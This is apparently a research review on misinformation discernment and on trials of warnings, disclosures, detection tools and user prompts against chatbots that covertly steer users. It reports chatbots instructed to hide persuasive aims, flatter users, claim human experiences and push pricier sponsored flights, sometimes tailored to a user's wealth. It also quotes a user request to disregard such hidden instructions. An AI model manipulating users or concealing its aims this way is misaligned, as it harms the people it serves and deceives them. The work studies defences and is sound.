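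Many studies had tried to deal with this problem by subtracting the average rating of false news from that of true news. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that this difference still mixes the ability to tell true news from false with general suspicion. Suppose that before training, a credulous reader flags 50% of false headlines and 15% of true ones, a difference of 35 points. Afterwards she flags 70% and 30%, a difference of 40 points. The larger difference suggests that she has improved, but her sensitivity (d′) has barely changed, from 1.04 to 1.05, and she has only become readier to flag headlines. The test in three countries used the same kind of subtraction to compare belief in true and false statements, so its finding that American fact-checks improved discernment needs the same caution.

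In the reanalysis, one large study of *Bad News* still showed a gain in sensitivity, of 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 people in India. However, everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test online with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the sets for half of them. Neither sensitivity nor suspicion changed significantly. Their sample was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, but could easily have missed one of 0.10.

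Four other teams repeated an early experiment on the game *Bad News*, but with more true posts. Playing the game lowered belief in the false posts, as before, and also in the true posts, by the same or nearly the same amount.

Feedback may help. Seabrooke and colleagues list a 2024 experiment with 2,558 people in which everyone played the game and some also did exercises that told them whether their judgments were right. Suspicion rose by 0.16 standard deviations with feedback and 0.35 without it. Sensitivity rose by just 0.06 with feedback and did not clearly change without it.

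Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), who support inoculation, have since published a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They combined 33 experiments on 37,025 people and separated sensitivity from response bias. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general.

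The psychologist Tom Stafford finds this persuasive but not decisive. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake news with unrealistically obvious signs of fakery, adding more of them does not remove it. He also cites the three-country experiment as independent evidence that inoculation only increases suspicion, but that experiment tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage, not games or training videos.

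The two sides may also be measuring somewhat different skills. *Bad News* teaches players to recognise manipulative techniques, which they can learn without getting better at telling whether a story is true. They might then distrust a true story told in outraged language and believe a false one told calmly. The second mistake matters more for hidden influence. Google DeepMind's chatbot could change people's views on policy even though more than nine-tenths of its replies contained no manipulative cues.

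### What surveys of trust can show

The largest regular survey of trust in news is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*. The 2026 edition covers almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. According to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based, 37% of them trust the news, the lowest figure since the institute began measuring trust in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

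Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. These users may have come to trust chatbots through good experience, or they may have trusted them before they started using them. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

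We also can't tell from these figures whether people have become worse at judging the news. If trust falls, people may be showing good judgment because they have noticed that the news has become less reliable. They may also have become more suspicious of everything, or shifted their trust from good outlets to bad ones. A question about trust in "the news" gets the same answer in all three cases. The questions about the media in Schiff and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation.

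Stafford cites a 2025 test by European broadcasters, led by the BBC, in which 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31% of answers, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. AI models have improved since, but on those results, users who withheld their trust had good reason for doubt. The 45% shouldn't be compared with the 44% of users who trust AI news, because one is a share of answers and the other a share of people.

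In *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*, Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) tested how well people in several countries could tell true claims from false ones, using claims that favoured or opposed Russia. People who relied on newspapers did better, but watching television news was not linked to better performance. Those who got news through messaging apps did worse and had stronger biases. Social media use was unrelated to how well people told true claims from false ones, even though people often blame it for misinformation.

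These are correlations, so they do not show that newspapers improve judgment. People who read newspapers may have known more about Russia to begin with. But testing belief in specific claims can reveal differences that asking about trust would miss, since two groups can trust the news equally but believe very different claims. Repeating the study every year with comparable claims would show whether people's ability to judge them is falling. Gehle and colleagues also found that people in countries with a freer press were better at judging pro-Russian claims, but that their biases differed between pro- and anti-Russian claims in line with the dominant story in their media.

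### Do people believe too little?

According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues Lea Nahon and Nyx Ng conclude that people are quite good at telling true information from false, and that bias more often leads them to doubt truths than to accept falsehoods. They therefore disagree with the assumption behind much of the worry about hidden influence, that people are too gullible. Partisanship plays a larger part in this bias than researchers had thought; a voter, for example, may reject an accurate report because it embarrasses her party.

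If they are right, a campaign that makes everyone more suspicious would worsen the more common mistake, which is doubting true information. That mistake can also do more harm than believing false information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare a person who wrongly believes that 5G masts cause COVID-19 with one who wrongly doubts that the vaccines work. The first might vandalise a mast, while the second may go without protection and infect other people.

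How well people judge news in an experiment depends on which headlines the researchers choose. People may be good at spotting crude fabrications but much worse at judging a plausible story from an unfamiliar outlet. Doubting a true report can also be reasonable, because a reader who knows that some sources are steered should not be fully confident in it.

Gawronski's finding is also about true and false information, but covert steering often doesn't require falsehoods. A customer who judged every statement correctly would still have heard only one side from the assistant that secretly promoted a broadband contract.

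## Trials of warnings, labels, training and detection tools

People can ignore a warning about manipulation, or it can make them reject good advice. A trial therefore needs to measure separately whether people notice an influence, whether they resist it, and whether they still accept good advice. Recent trials provide a fair amount of evidence on resistance, less on noticing, and almost none on whether people still accept good advice.

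The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, explains why a warning might work. Over a lifetime, people learn how salespeople, advertisers and others try to persuade them. When they recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently, so they see a car salesman's compliment as part of his pitch. A warning should therefore help most when it reveals an aim people had not already guessed.

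Forewarning means telling people about a persuasion attempt before it begins, which gives them time to think of objections. It may also cause reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose may become angry and do the opposite of what that person wants. A customer who examines a sales pitch closely can still accept a good offer, whereas one who wants to defy the salesman may turn it down.

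Disclosure can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which, after a disclosure, people gave biased advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Perhaps refusing the advice felt like accusing the adviser.

### Revealing a chatbot's aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) tested two kinds of disclosure on 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. They chose 60 policies on which chatbots had previously been especially persuasive. The chatbot introduced itself on behalf of a campaign, and the researchers instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that this was its goal.

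Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no disclosure. It rose by 13.1 points in a second group, which saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both identifying the chatbot as AI. The third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change participants' opinions, named the position it would argue for and quoted the instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Support in that group rose by 6.3 points.

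The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. This matters for European law because Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not to disclose the system's objective.

People who read the longer card said they had argued back more in their heads, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative. They were not significantly angrier, which suggests closer scrutiny rather than reactance. They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. But the card revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. People may have reacted more to learning that the chatbot had been instructed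 to hide something than to learning its aim.

A smaller shift is also not necessarily better. Some of the chatbot's arguments may have been good, and a person who discounted those because of the card was no better informed. To test whether disclosure improves judgment, researchers would need to vary the quality of the arguments as well as the card.

### A warning that needs no cooperation

The longer card works only if the chatbot's operator reports its instructions honestly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a general warning that anyone could give. It explained that chatbots make unintentional mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

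In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The general warning reduced the shift in their views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. A third group also learned which way the chatbot would argue, and the reduction was 3.5 points. This extra detail therefore added almost nothing, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

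Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut the shift by 48%. But when they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42. Both figures may understate the share of real persuasion that the warnings removed. The chatbot nearly always argued against a person's initial opinion, so part of the shift was probably regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent.

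The warnings had little effect on people's general trust in AI. People who had read one rated their trust 0.83 points lower on a 100-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.35 to 0.69). But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so nobody had the chance to reject impartial advice.

### Why the bookshop's labels did less

The "Sponsored" labels and warning in the bookshop experiment did not significantly reduce sponsored choices. The estimated reduction was about a sixth of the persuading assistant's 34.4-point lead over the neutral one, but the confidence interval extends to 44%, so the labels may have worked nearly as well as the political warnings.

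If the difference is real, the content of the warning may explain some of it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card described the chatbot's method, while Salvi and colleagues' labels described the books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed which books were sponsored but did not use this to judge what the assistant told them. But content cannot explain all of the difference, because telling people that an autocomplete tool was biased did not protect them either.

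The task is probably more important. Someone who distrusts an argument about housing can keep her existing opinion, but a book buyer often has no favourite already and must choose from what the assistant shows her. To reject the sponsored thriller, she needs a reason to prefer another book, and her information about the other books also comes from the assistant.

Timing explains less, because both the bookshop trial and the British trial warned people beforehand and kept a reminder on the screen. Neither tested a warning that people had read weeks earlier or had already seen many times.

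### Training beforehand or warning on the spot

Inoculation, the training method behind the game *Bad News*, goes back to William McGuire's work in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation also protected people against arguments the training had not covered. In one field experiment, about 5.4 million people saw 90-second training videos in YouTube ad slots. Most of this research concerns posts and headlines, which cannot adapt to the reader as a chatbot can.

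*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) compared training with warnings during a conversation. The 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate users in 10 of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them, favouring a brand or claiming to remember the smell of fresh bread. In two groups, a separate program, shown as a cartoon dog, barked when it detected manipulation and asked the user to reconsider. Other participants read a briefing on the tactics instead, and some also wrote an example. All participants could flag suspicious messages.

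| Group (30 people each) | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Barks that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Barks that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible barks reduced compliance significantly. In one decision, half of the unaided group (15 people) chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% (4 people) of those who could dismiss the barks. These groups are too small to conclude that briefings do not work or that a written reply makes a warning worse.

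Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that the barks helped people resist without making them more aware. The low flagging rate is weak evidence for this, because people had little reason to report a message the dog had just barked at. But people who got the barks also didn't rate their conversations as more manipulative than others did. The reverse also happened, with people flagging the chatbot's claims to human experience most often but still following 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them.

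The dog barked at too many harmless replies. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, it barked at about 87% of the replies scripted to be manipulative and about 23% of the others. If 20 in 1,000 replies were manipulative in ordinary use, those rates would mean barks at about 17 of them and about 220 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten barks would be false alarms. Users might soon ignore the dog, or they might reject good suggestions. The trial's main measure covers only the manipulative suggestions, but people also made choices after ordinary replies, and comparing those choices would show whether false alarms did any harm.

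### Marking manipulative tactics

Smith and colleagues built a system called DISARM. After a chatbot's third reply, it displays a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Small tags then mark replies that apply emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When a user clicks on a reply, DISARM highlights the phrase that applies the pressure, names the tactic and describes the hidden aim it may serve. A summary resembling a nutrition label counts the tactics used so far.

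In a trial with 488 Americans, people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. Their beliefs moved by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot was steering them without DISARM, and by 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. People who used DISARM also trusted the chatbot's good intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0.

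Few people confronted the chatbot. DISARM users challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in 40.5% they just continued the conversation. Someone reading the conversations could easily have underestimated how much these users were resisting.

General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, but the researchers measured it after telling everyone about the manipulation, so they can't tell from this result how DISARM alone would affect trust. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among DISARM users than in the other group.

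The trial gave DISARM an advantage it would not have in practice. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic it planned to use, and DISARM displayed that record, which a company with something to hide would not supply. When the researchers had another AI model look for tactics in the text alone, it barely agreed with human readers, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect. The two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49, so the tactics may be hard to define.

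It is also unclear how much the tags contributed, since the opening notice may have been enough to make people suspicious. Researchers could give one group only the notice and another group tags on randomly chosen replies. If random tags protected people as well as the real ones, DISARM would be making people more suspicious but no better at recognising manipulation. A trial with an honest chatbot would show how much good advice this suspicion led people to reject.

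### Manipulative wording and changed beliefs

Even a perfect detector of manipulative tactics would not show whether a conversation had changed anyone's mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) studied belief change using Puppet, a collection of 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, a benevolent one in others and none in the rest. Before and after each conversation, people rated a relevant statement, such as that overworking can improve life outcomes, from 0 to 100.

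The researchers first applied existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception. Eight of the nine resulting scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of 0.14.

They then gave four AI models each conversation and the person's starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Even the best model, GPT-4o, had a typical error of 20 points, compared with about 22 for always guessing the average shift. Part of the correlation may come from the starting ratings, because someone who begins at 95 has little room to rise. The researchers could check this by testing how well the starting rating alone predicts the shift. All four models are now old, and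 newer ones may do better.

Detecting manipulative wording and predicting belief change are different tasks, because wording is a feature of the text, while belief change also depends on the reader. A guilt trip may persuade some readers and not others, and one-sided advice like the broadband assistant's may convince many people without any suspicious wording. Predicting belief change would also be a poor basis for warnings, because it would trigger one whenever someone learned something.

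### Protection without noticing

People can also protect a decision without working out whether anyone is trying to influence it. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this on chatbots for a travel site with hidden instructions that favoured sponsoring airlines. A simulated user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700. They added short requests to the user's message and counted how often the chatbot recommended the sponsored flight. Ten of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download them.

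| Added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The table may have helped less than the paper's title suggests, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well without one. Travellers can state such a rule when two flights differ mainly in price, but a reader who wants a gripping thriller has no equivalent rule to state. The experiment also involved no human users, so it does not show how many people would think to make the request. And a company could tell its chatbot to leave some flights out of the table.

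**Writing down an opinion beforehand** makes a later change visible but does not prevent it. All participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial recorded their opinions before talking to the chatbot, yet the opinions of those who did not learn its aim still shifted by about 13 points. Making a decision before seeing the AI's answer may offer more protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance on AI, but also a study where three such measures failed among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Those studies concerned unthinking acceptance of AI recommendations, not hidden steering.

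**Asking for the strongest opposing case** has hardly any direct evidence to support it. In the DISARM trial, 5.5% of users' messages asked for another perspective, but the people who asked may already have been harder to persuade. A chatbot with a hidden aim could also give a weak version of the opposing case, so asking a different system, preferably from another company, would be safer.

**An independent second source** has better support, at least for beliefs. After an AI system made people more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory, a correction reversed the effect. It is less clear whether a second source protects shoppers. A simple trial could test this by letting a random half of the bookshop's customers read reviews before choosing.

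**Audits with paired accounts** can find tailoring that no single user could see. An auditor asks the same question from accounts that differ in one respect, much as the election test compared ChatGPT's answers with memory on and off. Maier and colleagues made a similar comparison using simulated users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. With the site's commission at 1%, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. The method misses a slant that every account receives equally. To find that, the auditor needs an outside standard, such as a list of all available fares.

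### Trusting the detector

Detection tools can themselves be wrong or biased. Maier and colleagues had three AI models judge the same 1,000 replies, and the models classed 47%, 65% and 71% of them as recommending the sponsored flight. The models' estimates of how often a chatbot had concealed a sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that faulty monitors can turn people away from accurate information.

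The owner of a tool could do this deliberately. A browser company might flag a rival's sales talk and leave its own unmarked, and users who relied on the flags would be less wary of the company's own sales talk. Keeping the tool separate from the chatbot's maker removes one conflict of interest. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, such as the one Poonsiriwong and colleagues used, and it could eventually run on the user's own device, so that private conversations stay there.

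Users still have to rely on someone to examine a detection tool, but they do not have to take its maker's word. Independent testers can run it on both manipulative and honest conversations, publish its hit and false-alarm rates, and check whether it treats the same sales pitch differently when the product belongs to the tool's owner.
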